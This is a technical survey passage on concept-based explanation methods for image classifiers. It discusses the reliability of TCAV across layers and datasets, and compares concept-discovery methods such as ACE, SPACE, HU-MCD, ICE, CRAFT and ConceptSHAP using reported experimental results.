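Each TCAV score is computed for one layer, which the user has to choose. The accuracy of the linear classifier helps with this choice, because a layer in which it cannot recognise the concept is a poor place to test. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to recognise throughout the network, while objects became easier in later layers.

Two layers can both encode a concept well and still give it contradictory scores. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Elements, a dataset of computer-generated shapes in which the researchers control which concepts define each class. The linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs,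 "striped" had a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes in a late layer but no clear effect in earlier ones, although the linear classifiers were over 96% accurate in all of these layers.

Nicolson and colleagues explain this by comparing the effects of CAVs from different layers. They call two CAVs equivalent if moving the earlier layer's activations along its CAV always has the same effect on the later layer as moving that layer's activations along its own CAV. They proved that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier CAV. A trained network is unlikely to meet this condition, so CAVs from different layers probably represent different aspects of the concept.

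To measure how often the layers disagree, they compared each layer's score with the average score of random CAVs, which serves as the neutral value. Their consistency score is

|2 × (share of layers above the neutral value − 0.5)|.

If three of four layers are above it, the consistency is 0.5. If two are above and two below, the consistency is 0. The average consistency was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, but consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14%. *E-TCAV* (2026) also reports disagreement between layers.

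Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. If the results differ between layers, the test is usually inconclusive. Scores from layers near the output measure a more direct influence on the prediction, which may justify giving them more weight, but the user should decide on the weighting before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick the layer that supports a favoured explanation.

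### The images that define the concept

A CAV represents whatever distinguishes the concept images from the counterexamples, which may not be what the user had in mind. To check, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other images by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When they sorted images of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits in the example photographs. A user who saw this would know that a high score for "CEO" might reflect clothing.

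Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much a CAV depends on the dataset its images come from. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. The CAVs recognised their concepts fairly well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, so they were almost at right angles. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

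One likely reason is that the datasets show the concepts in different settings and at different rates. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Two CAVs at right angles can still give the same TCAV score. A gradient of (2, 1), for instance, gives positive sensitivity along both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the scores may also differ, so Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using concept images that resemble the network's training data.

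They also question explanations in which the concept is harder to learn than the class. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets or showers, it probably does not recognise a bathroom by first finding those objects. They measured how well concepts and classes were learned using normalised average precision, which allows for differences in how common they are. The median was 7.6% for concepts from Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for scene classes. All five main concepts in an explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than the class itself. This is a good reason to doubt such explanations, but it does not disprove them, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable prediction.

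Counterexamples can matter as much as the concept images. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three possible misleading clues: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. With random skin images as counterexamples, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were images labelled as lacking the feature.

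The improvement also made the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, often more similar to each other than to those of other concepts, probably because they shared the same counterexamples. They may have represented the presence of any vascular structure. Many of the TCAV scores still looked convincing, because they agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. Someone who looked only at the scores would therefore have missed the problem. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

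The position of a concept in the example images can also influence the CAV. In a convolutional network, each part of the activation corresponds to a region of the image, so a map can show how strongly the CAV depends on each region. For "dark borders", the map was strongest at the top. Randomly flipping some of the example images made the classifier more accurate, but the map remained uneven. The evidence on rulers stayed inconclusive because the effect was positive in one layer and negative in another.

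Comparing CAVs for the same concept in different positions can reveal that a network depends on where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and made separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. The TCAV score was high for stripes on the left and often not significant for stripes on the right.

### Concepts that occur together

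If two concepts usually occur together, the CAV for one may partly represent the other, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. A network trained on it had a high TCAV score for "red" in the class "striped triangles", even though colour does not define the class. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. Because its CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in somewhat similar directions, the score for "red" included part of the effect of "triangle".

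Concepts that exclude each other can also be entangled. The CAV for "red" pointed away from the CAVs for "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue" and "not green". The cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts reveals both patterns. But it does not show which of the concepts the network uses, and the user can only compare concepts that someone has thought of.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, deal with correlation by analysing all the concepts together. Their method needs a set of images with a value for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. It works as follows:

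1. Find a weighted combination of the concepts and the outcome, and a weighted combination of the layer's units, that have the greatest possible covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
2. Subtract what these combinations explain and repeat the search on the remainder, until a new pair adds very little.
3. Within each pair, give credit first to the concept or outcome with the largest weight. The next one gets credit only for variance that the previous ones do not explain, and so on.
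4. Add up the credits. The result is each concept's share of the layer's variance, plus a share that remains unexplained.

Suppose sex explains 50% of the variance in one combination of units, income has no effect of its own, and the correlation between sex and income is 0.6. If income were tested alone, it would appear to explain 18% of the variance (0.6² × 50%). If sex has the larger weight, ICON attributes the full 50% to sex and none to income.

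Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true shares, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the last two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of the seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output itself, an ordinary regression method did slightly better than ICON.

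They then trained networks on skin images and added an artificial microscope-lens mark to some pictures of melanoma. As the mark became more common in the training images, the importance ICON gave it at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. To test for false alarms, they analysed a network that had never seen the mark, using images in which the mark was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the mark less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The share given by a linear probe (a classifier trained to detect the concept in the activations) rose to as much as 12%, and two CAV-based scores stayed high. This comparison assumes that a network ignores a mark it never saw in training, which is plausible but not certain.

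A medical example provides stronger evidence because the researchers checked ICON's explanation by retraining the network. The network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. They compared ICON only with a linear probe here, so the example does not show what TCAV would have found.

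ICON's rule for shared variance is a convention that reduces false alarms. If a network uses both sex and income, ICON doesn't count the variance they share toward income, so it may understate income's role. The method also measures how much of a layer's variance a concept explains, not the concept's effect on the prediction. In the skin images, the microscope mark appeared in the early layers of every network but reached the output only in those that had learned to use it. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers and confirming important findings with a separate test.

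### Concepts without a single direction

A CAV relies on a flat boundary that separates images with the concept from images without it. Training doesn't necessarily arrange a layer's activations this way, because it teaches the network to separate classes, not concepts. Suppose that in a layer with two units, tigers lie near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the lions and cows.

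*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the flat boundary with a curved one, using a support vector classifier with a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are. An activation belongs to the concept's region if it lies closer to concept examples than to counterexamples. The region can consist of separate clusters, such as one for tigers and one for zebras. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its images whose activations fall inside the region.

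These classifiers recognised concepts more accurately than linear ones, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared both scores with the share of each class's images that people had labelled as containing the concept. The table shows the correlations.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.86 | 0.52 |

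The comparison favours TCAR because it judges both methods by how often the concept is present in a class, which is what TCAR measures. TCAV measures whether the concept raises the logit, and a concept can be common in a class without doing so. Asphalt would probably get a high TCAR score for "police van" even if it has no effect on the network's output. Still, this difference doesn't explain some of the odd TCAV results. For American crows, the scores suggested that yellow wings count in favour of the class.

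Concept activation regions are a good way to check whether a layer encodes a concept that a linear classifier misses, but they don't replace the sensitivity test. If only a curved boundary separates the concept's examples from the others, a single CAV represents the concept poorly and its TCAV score is unreliable.

### Faster computation

Training hundreds of linear classifiers for each concept and layer takes a long time in large networks. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) replaces this training with a simple calculation: subtract the average activation of all the images, concept and random, from the average activation of the concept images, then scale the result to length 1. For example, if the concept images average (3, 5) and an equal number of random images average (0, 1), the overall average is (1.5, 3). The difference is (1.5, 2), which gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8).

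FastCAV was 46 times faster on average than training a linear support vector machine, the usual type of classifier for this task. With ViT-B/16, a common vision network, computing one CAV took 1.1 seconds instead of 50.5. At that rate, 500 runs for each concept and layer take about 9 minutes instead of 7 hours. The two methods recognised concepts about equally well, with an accuracy of 82% for FastCAV and 81% for the support vector machine. Their CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.82.

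FastCAV was also more stable. When Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images and changed only the random ones, its CAVs had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.41 for those from the support vector machine. Part of the difference comes from randomness in the algorithm they used to train the support vector machine. Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend a CAV based on averages, which seems a sensible default. Averages could do worse than a trained classifier if the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so comparing the accuracy of both on a few concepts is still worthwhile.

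### What to report with a TCAV score

A reader can judge a TCAV score only with some information about how the user obtained it. A careful report should include:

- every layer tested, with the score and the classifier's accuracy on new images for each, including layers where the result was not significant;
- the number and source of the concept images. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept, although Kim and colleagues sometimes managed with 30;
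- the type of counterexamples, the number of random sets and the number of images in each, along with the spread of the scores and the neutral value used in the significance test;
- the related concepts tested and the similarity between their CAVs, so that a reader can see, for instance, whether "striped" was ever compared with "black and white";
- the average sensitivity, or another measure of its size, since the score counts only signs.

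## Discovering concepts from image segments: ACE and its successors

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone has thought of and collected images for. Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) to remove this limit. ACE cuts photographs of a class into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations in the network, and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. Each group is a candidate concept, which a person still has to name.

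Ghorbani and colleagues set three requirements for a concept: meaningfulness (each example makes sense to people, who agree on its meaning), coherency (the examples look alike and differ from those of other concepts) and importance (the correct prediction depends on the concept). The first two can conflict. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of their paper called the requirements ill-defined and pointed out that cars are a meaningful concept but can look very different from one another. ACE groups segments by similarity, so it is better suited to textures and standard parts, such as wheels, than to varied categories.

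### How ACE works

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3 and 100 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The procedure for one class is:

1. Take 50 training images of the class.
2. Divide each image into superpixels with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Do this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures.
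3. Fill the area around each segment with grey and stretch the result to the network's input size, ignoring the original proportions.
4. Run each segment through the network and record its activation in a late layer called mixed_8.
5. Sort the activations into 25 groups with k-means, and keep only the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
6. Discard groups that come from too few images or have too few segments.
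7. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining group, using its segments as the concept images.

Fifty images with 145 segments each give about 7,250 segments. Step 5 keeps at most 1,000 of them, so ACE discards at least 86% before it measures whether any of them matter.

The filter in step 6 can remove concepts that are important but rare. It keeps a group if the segments come from more than half of the images, or from more than a quarter if the group has over 50 segments. It always keeps a group with over 100 segments. (These sizes must refer to the groups before trimming, since no trimmed group has more than 40 segments.) Suppose five of the 50 photographs have a watermark, and each watermark produces three segments. ACE would drop this group of 15, even if the watermark determines the prediction for those five photographs.

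Grouping segments by activation assumes that segments with similar activations also look alike to people. The researchers compared several layers and chose mixed_8 because earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones at matching objects. The assumption sometimes fails. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similarly high scores. The network may represent them differently, or k-means may have split one concept because it has to produce 25 groups.

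### Do people recognise the concepts?

Thirty people took an intruder test in which they saw six images and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts from Broden, compared with 17% for guessing. This is strong evidence that ACE's concepts are coherent, but it does not show that they are better than hand-labelled ones, because ACE keeps only the most similar segments, while a hand-labelled concept may include varied examples.

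In a second study, people compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class, and judged the concept's segments more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described the concept in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Only a reader told "face" would expect the network to ignore a person seen from behind.

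### Does the network need them?

To test importance, Ghorbani and colleagues segmented 1,000 new images and matched each segment to its most similar concept. Removing the five highest-ranked concepts made the network misclassify over 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Showing the network only those five restored about 80% of its original accuracy. Neither figure is adjusted for how much of the image the concepts cover. Five concepts may cover most of an object, and hiding that much would mislead almost any classifier. Images with pieces missing also differ from the network's training data, which could itself cause errors.

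ACE is most useful when it finds concepts that people would not have thought to test. For the class "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys highest, ahead of the ball. Someone using TCAV would probably have tested "ball" and "hoop" instead. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images inspected, so they are a reliable clue in this dataset.

In another test, the researchers checked whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without the structure of the object. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, including "zebra", and more than 40% for over half of the classes. The paper gives the chance of a correct guess as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%, so 40% is still 400 times better than guessing.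 For many classes, the network needs little information about how the parts fit together. In the classes with poor results, the arrangement may matter, or ACE may have missed something that the network uses.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that high TCAV scores do not guarantee a complete explanation. They are also concerned about concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a network labels a part "faulty" when exactly one of its two screws is present. Adding the left screw raises the "faulty" score if the right one is missing and lowers it if the right one is there. If both kinds of fault are equally common, each screw gets a TCAV score of about 0.5, and the significance test discards both concepts, even though they are the only ones the network uses.

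### What resizing does to small features

ACE stretches every segment to the full input size, which greatly enlarges small ones. If a segment 30 pixels wide becomes 300 pixels wide, a 3-pixel hole in it grows to 30 pixels. This may do little harm for zebras, which appear at many distances in the training images. But a camera on a production line takes every picture from the same distance, and the size of a hole may determine whether it counts as a defect.

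*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) avoids resizing. It cuts each image into a grid of squares and uses a heat map to select the 10% that matter most to the prediction. It then repeats each selected square until it fills the input, so a 3-pixel hole stays 3 pixels wide. For clustering, SPACE replaces k-means with OPTICS, which finds dense groups of any shape and does not need their number in advance. It then scores the groups with TCAV, as ACE does.

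The researchers compared the two methods on three sets of industrial images, using three network architectures and training each network ten times. They judged by eye whether each extracted concept showed the feature that defines the class, such as a crack. The table gives the percentage of concepts that did. Each range covers the averages for the three architectures.

| Method and setting | Cracked concrete | Stained metal nuts | Stained leather |
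|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 15, 50 and 80 superpixels together | 45–83 | 23–37 | 9–11 |
| ACE, 15 superpixels | 24–79 | 2–15 | 3–15 |
| ACE, 50 superpixels | 33–78 | 12–16 | 2–4 |
| ACE, 200 superpixels | 14–23 | 12–20 | 0–1 |
| SPACE, 5 × 5 squares | 89–95 | 100 | 45–100 |
| SPACE, 8 × 8 squares | 87–96 | 43–70 | 30–53 |

ACE's results depend heavily on the number of superpixels, and using all three resolutions together usually works best. SPACE is also sensitive to its settings. With 7 × 7 squares, its share for one architecture on leather fell to 13%.

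SPACE has higher shares partly because it returns so few concepts. On the metal nuts with 5 × 5 squares, it found one, which showed the stain. ACE's standard setting found about ten, of which two to four showed the stain. ACE therefore found more relevant concepts but also irrelevant ones, which would matter little if the TCAV scores reliably separated the two.

On the concrete images, the scores failed to do this. In three example runs on a network that was 99.9% accurate, most of ACE's crack concepts scored close to 0, which would mean that cracks count against the class "cracked". SPACE found one crack concept in each of its two runs, with a score of 1. Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame ACE's segmentation, padding and resizing, but their experiment can't separate the effects of these steps because SPACE changes all three, as well as the clustering. They also judged the concepts by eye,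 which could have favored their own method, although cracks and red stains are easy to recognize.

In a case from a real factory, a network that detected pinholes, tiny defects in cast metal parts, was 100% accurate on the test images. SPACE found that the network relied on pinholes but also on a yellow line along an edge and on letters on the back of the part. An expert explained that the defective and good parts in the dataset came from different moulds, which differed slightly in shape and lettering. The network would therefore have been unreliable on new parts. ACE found the yellow line but no concept specific to pinholes, which wrongly suggested that the network did not use the pinholes at all.

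This case also shows a weakness in the comparison above. The letters do not define the class, so they would count as a failure under the table's measure, yet they were one of the most valuable things SPACE found.

Tiling creates seams where the copies meet, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE if the images already contain features that resemble seams. The squares must also be large enough to contain the features of interest.

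### Padding, superpixels and clustering

A segment padded with grey is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the grey or to the segment's outline. ACE makes this problem worse by using whole photographs as the random images for TCAV. A linear classifier can then separate the concept images from the random ones by their padding alone, so the CAV may partly represent "grey surround". SPACE tiles its random images in the same way as its concept images. An ACE user could similarly use padded segments from other classes as counterexamples, which is simple and seems worth doing.

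Superpixels follow changes in colour, so they may cut an object in two or merge part of it with the background. In the original study, incoherent concepts were rare and never reached the top five of any class. Results were less coherent at a larger scale. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used ACE to extract 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes, with GoogLeNet as the network and ten groups per class instead of 25. For the class "tiger cat", many of the concepts were random or incomprehensible patches.

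Confusing concepts may come from mislabelled training data as well as from the segmentation. In 11 images labelled "tiger cat", the network predicted "tiger", and the animals did appear to be tigers. The concept that counted most strongly against "tiger cat" was a pattern of tiger stripes. It is therefore worth checking the original photographs before attributing a confusing set of concepts to ACE.

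The choice of clustering algorithm also affects the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three and found that k-means gave the best results for ACE. *CENDRe* (2026), which extracts concepts from time series such as sensor readings, tests three clustering methods on artificial data with planted patterns. K-means scored 0.66 on how well its concepts tracked the moments that mattered to the model, while the other two scored 0.79 and 0.86. Yet k-means covered the planted patterns best, so concepts that match the patterns in the data well can still be a poor guide to what the model uses.

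There is less evidence on how much ACE's concepts change between runs on the same network. Posada-Moreno and colleagues report only averages over their ten training runs, not the spread. Since k-means starts from random centres and the 50 images are a random sample, a user should run ACE several times and trust only the concepts that recur.

### Replacing superpixels with object masks

Two methods replace superpixels with the unnamed masks of the original Segment Anything Model (SAM), which follow the boundaries of objects much better.

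*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) applied SAM to one image at a time. Its method, EAC, measures the importance of each region by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the class probability when the region becomes visible, over all the orders in which the regions could appear. Suppose an image shows a dog and a ball. The probability of "dog" is 0.1 with both regions hidden, 0.7 with only the dog visible, 0.2 with only the ball visible and 0.9 with both visible. The dog adds 0.6 if it appears first and 0.7 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 0.65, compared with 0.15 for the ball.

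An image with 20 regions has over a million combinations, so EAC samples 50,000 of them. Because running the classifier on these samples took more than 24 hours per image, EAC trains a small surrogate for each image. The surrogate predicts the features that the classifier would compute from the visible regions and passes them to the classifier's final layer. This reduces the time to about four minutes.

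The evaluation reveals the regions in order of importance and averages the class probability as they appear. On ImageNet, EAC scored 83.4 out of 100, while the next best method, LIME with superpixels, scored 76.6. When the evaluation hid the regions instead, a lower score was better, and EAC had a small lead, with 23.8 compared with 25.3 for the next best method. EAC's advantage comes only partly from better regions. In a separate test with SAM's regions, replacing EAC's surrogate with a linear one lowered the score for revealing regions by 3.7 points on ImageNet and 12.2 on COCO.

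Six graduate students also chose the most understandable explanation for 200 images, with three of them judging each image. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and the majority chose EAC on 137 of these. This measures which explanations people prefer, but not whether they learned anything true about the classifier. The main evaluation did not include ACE. EAC can show that one wheel mattered in one photograph, but unlike ACE, it does not group wheels from many photographs into a concept.

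Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, stay closer to ACE. Their method, HU-MCD, uses SAM to segment 400 images of a class and clusters the segments' activations. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image, so the user does not have to choose it.

HU-MCD also avoids grey padding and resizing. It passes a mask through the network along with the image, and after the first layer it removes any values that depend only on the hidden area. The first layer still receives a narrow band around the segment, because cutting exactly along the edge could destroy the shape of a small object such as a tyre. Unlike ACE, HU-MCD also measures how much its explanation leaves out, by splitting the class logit into one contribution per concept and a remainder that the concepts do not cover.

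In a study, 41 participants had to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. They also marked the concepts they recognised and described each in a word or two. The table compares HU-MCD with ACE and with MCD, an earlier version of HU-MCD that does not segment the images. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts recognised | Concepts recognised and described differently from the others |
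|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2 | 67.1 | 61.0 |
| ACE | 42.9 | 45.7 | 37.8 |
| MCD | 31.2 | 50.3 | 38.4 |

Grobrügge and colleagues put the chance level for matching at 20% and excluded anyone who scored below it. ACE's 42.9% is far below the 99% in the original intruder test, but the tasks differ. Spotting an intruder requires only that a concept's examples resemble one another. In the matching task, people also had to distinguish the concept from four others of the same class, which is hard if the list contains near-duplicates such as wavy and calm water. A reader of an explanation has to make the same distinction, so matching is the more relevant test.

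HU-MCD also did better than ACE when the researchers hid or revealed concepts in order of importance. In the revealing test, ACE's order was almost no better than a random one, whereas the original finding was that five concepts restored most of the accuracy. One likely reason is that the newer test measures accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, so large concepts no longer have an advantage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACE because its TCAV scores apply to the whole class, while HU-MCD scores each concept's importance separately for every image.

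SAM's masks outline objects and parts that people recognise, but a network may divide images differently. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), which proposes a competing method, HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes of objects. If a classifier recognises leopards by their spots, SAM may outline the whole leopard, and the explanation would not show that the shape is irrelevant. SAM 3 could mark the spots, but only if someone thought to ask for them. For now, it makes sense to use ACE's finer superpixels alongside SAM when the network might be relying on texture or colour.

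## Discovering concepts by factorising activations

ACE assigns every image segment to exactly one group, so it cannot represent the mixture in a patch of a zebra photograph that shows both stripes and grass. Factorisation methods instead approximate each activation as a weighted sum of concepts. Adding the concepts back together also shows how much of the activation, and of the prediction, they leave out.

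### Activations as sums of concepts

Suppose we stack the activations of many patches as the rows of a matrix A. Factorisation looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a concept, a direction in activation space. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. Researchers call W a dictionary and call the process of finding it dictionary learning.

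For example, take a layer with three units and two concepts, "stripes" (2, 0, 1) and "grass" (0, 3, 1). A patch with amounts (2, 1) has the activation

2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3).

If the classifier gives the three units the weights (1, −0.5, 0) for the class "zebra", the logit is 4 − 1.5 + 0 = 2.5. Stripes contribute 4 and grass contributes −1.5, so the contributions sum exactly to the logit. The amounts are less informative because they depend on how the rows are scaled. Doubling the stripes row to (4, 0, 2) and halving its amount to 1 gives the same activation, and stripes still contribute 4.

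### One problem, four sets of constraints

In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues showed that the main discovery methods all minimise the same quantity, the sum of the squared entries of A − UW. They differ in what they allow U and W to be:

- **K-means**, which ACE uses, allows one concept per patch, always in the amount 1.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** requires the concepts to be at right angles to each other and allows negative amounts.
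- **Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** allows no negative numbers in U or W.
- **A sparse autoencoder** computes U from A with a small neural network and allows only a few non-zero amounts per patch.

If "stripes" and "grass" were the centres of two clusters, k-means would assign the patch above to "stripes", which is slightly nearer, and rebuild it as (2, 0, 1). The explanation would omit grass, and the logit would be 2 instead of 2.5. PCA could not return these two concepts because they are not quite at right angles, but NMF could. NMF needs activations without negative values, which many networks produce because they replace negative values with zero.

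PCA gives the smallest possible error for a given number of concepts. However, it describes how patches differ, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every photograph of a dog. It can also assign a patch a negative amount of a concept such as stripes, which is hard to interpret.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the last layer of a ResNet-50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. The error is relative to the size of the activation. The last column measures how much the concepts changed when the method used a different subset of the images.

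| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of amounts that are zero | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

NMF is almost as accurate as PCA and far more stable, which makes it a good default. But even PCA leaves an error about half the size of the activation. Whether this matters depends on how much of the missing part affects the prediction.

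### Rebuilding the prediction

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (ICE; Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) finds concepts for one class, as ACE does, but uses NMF instead of clustering segments. A convolutional network's activation has one list of numbers for each position in the image, and ICE treats each list as a row of A. The amounts in U therefore show where each concept appears in the image, without any segmentation, padding or resizing.

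The best non-negative factorisation is hard to compute, so software alternates between improving U with W fixed and improving W with U fixed until the error stops falling. The result may be only a local optimum. For a new image, the software keeps W fixed and solves only for the amounts.

ICE then passes the rebuilt activation UW through the rest of the network and measures fidelity as the share of images that keep their original prediction. On ImageNet and on bird photographs, PCA had the highest fidelity, NMF was slightly lower and clustering was lowest. With 30 or more concepts, a classifier that used the rebuilt activations was only 2 to 5% less accurate than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the original with this classifier where a correct explanation is essential, because the explanation describes the replacement's computation exactly.

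They also asked 157 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class, so guessing would be correct 20% of the time. HU-MCD's developers later used the same task.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

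PCA's concepts were much harder to recognise, despite their better fidelity. NMF's lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, people were about 78% confident with both NMF and PCA, but those who saw PCA's concepts were right half as often. User confidence is therefore a poor way to compare these methods.

### Splitting concepts and ranking them

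A classifier's last layers push images of the same class together, so several concepts can merge into one. CRAFT deals with this by returning to an earlier layer. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe the following procedure:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut crops from them and enlarge each crop to the network's input size.
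3. Apply NMF to the crops' activations.
4. Score the importance of each concept.
5. If a concept is unclear, take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and apply NMF to their activations in an earlier layer. This yields sub-concepts.

Many networks see crops during training, so crops should cause fewer artefacts than ACE's grey padding. However, crops still enlarge small features, which is the problem SPACE addressed.

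To score importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the output Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

S_i = E[Var(Y | all the other multipliers)] / Var(Y).

This is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i can vary. In the zebra example, Y = 4m₁ − 1.5m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers. The variance of each term is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so the index is 16/18.25 = 0.88 for stripes and 0.12 for grass. The index includes effects that arise only in combination with other concepts, but it has no sign, so a reader could not tell from it that grass counts against "zebra".

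When the layer feeds straight into the logits, simpler scores are enough. Fel and colleagues (2023) proved that, in this case, four standard methods give the best possible ranking of concepts for tests that remove or restore them. One of these methods, occlusion, removes a concept and records the change in the logit, which is 4 for stripes and −1.5 for grass.

CRAFT also traces each concept back to the pixels. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two main concepts CRAFT found were dirt, which is common in images of that class, and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

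CRAFT has stronger evidence than most methods that its explanations help people. Fel and colleagues used an existing benchmark in which participants study a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predict its output on new images. The scores below are the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves (biased classifier) | Fossil and modern leaves | Two kinds of fox |
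|---|---|---|---|
| Best heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT was most useful for revealing the bias. In the leaf task it barely beat the best heat map, and in the fox task, a test of complex errors, people did worse with its explanations than with none.

The benefit of sub-concepts is smaller. Non-experts found the intruder among five crops 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

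### How much of the prediction the concepts cover

A set of recognisable concepts can still leave out something essential. Yeh and colleagues therefore defined a completeness score, which compares the accuracy achievable from the concepts with that of the original model:

η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of model − accuracy of guessing).

Suppose a model with 50 classes is 90% accurate, and 81% accurate when it uses only the concepts. Random guessing would be 2% accurate, so completeness is (81 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.90. To find the accuracy from concepts alone, the researchers measure how closely each part of an image matches each concept and set weak matches to zero. A small network learns to turn these scores back into an activation, and the rest of the original model uses that activation to make the prediction.

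Their method, ConceptSHAP, also uses completeness to find the concepts. It searches for directions that predict the label well, lie close to their nearest image patches and differ from one another. It then gives each concept a Shapley value, using the same averaging as EAC but with completeness in place of the class probability:

s_i = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)].

Here m is the number of concepts, and the sum covers every set S of the other concepts. This can detect concepts that matter only in combination. In the earlier example of a part that is faulty when exactly one of two screws is present, either screw alone gives a completeness of 0 and both together give 1. Each screw therefore gets a value of 0.5, but TCAV would discard both.

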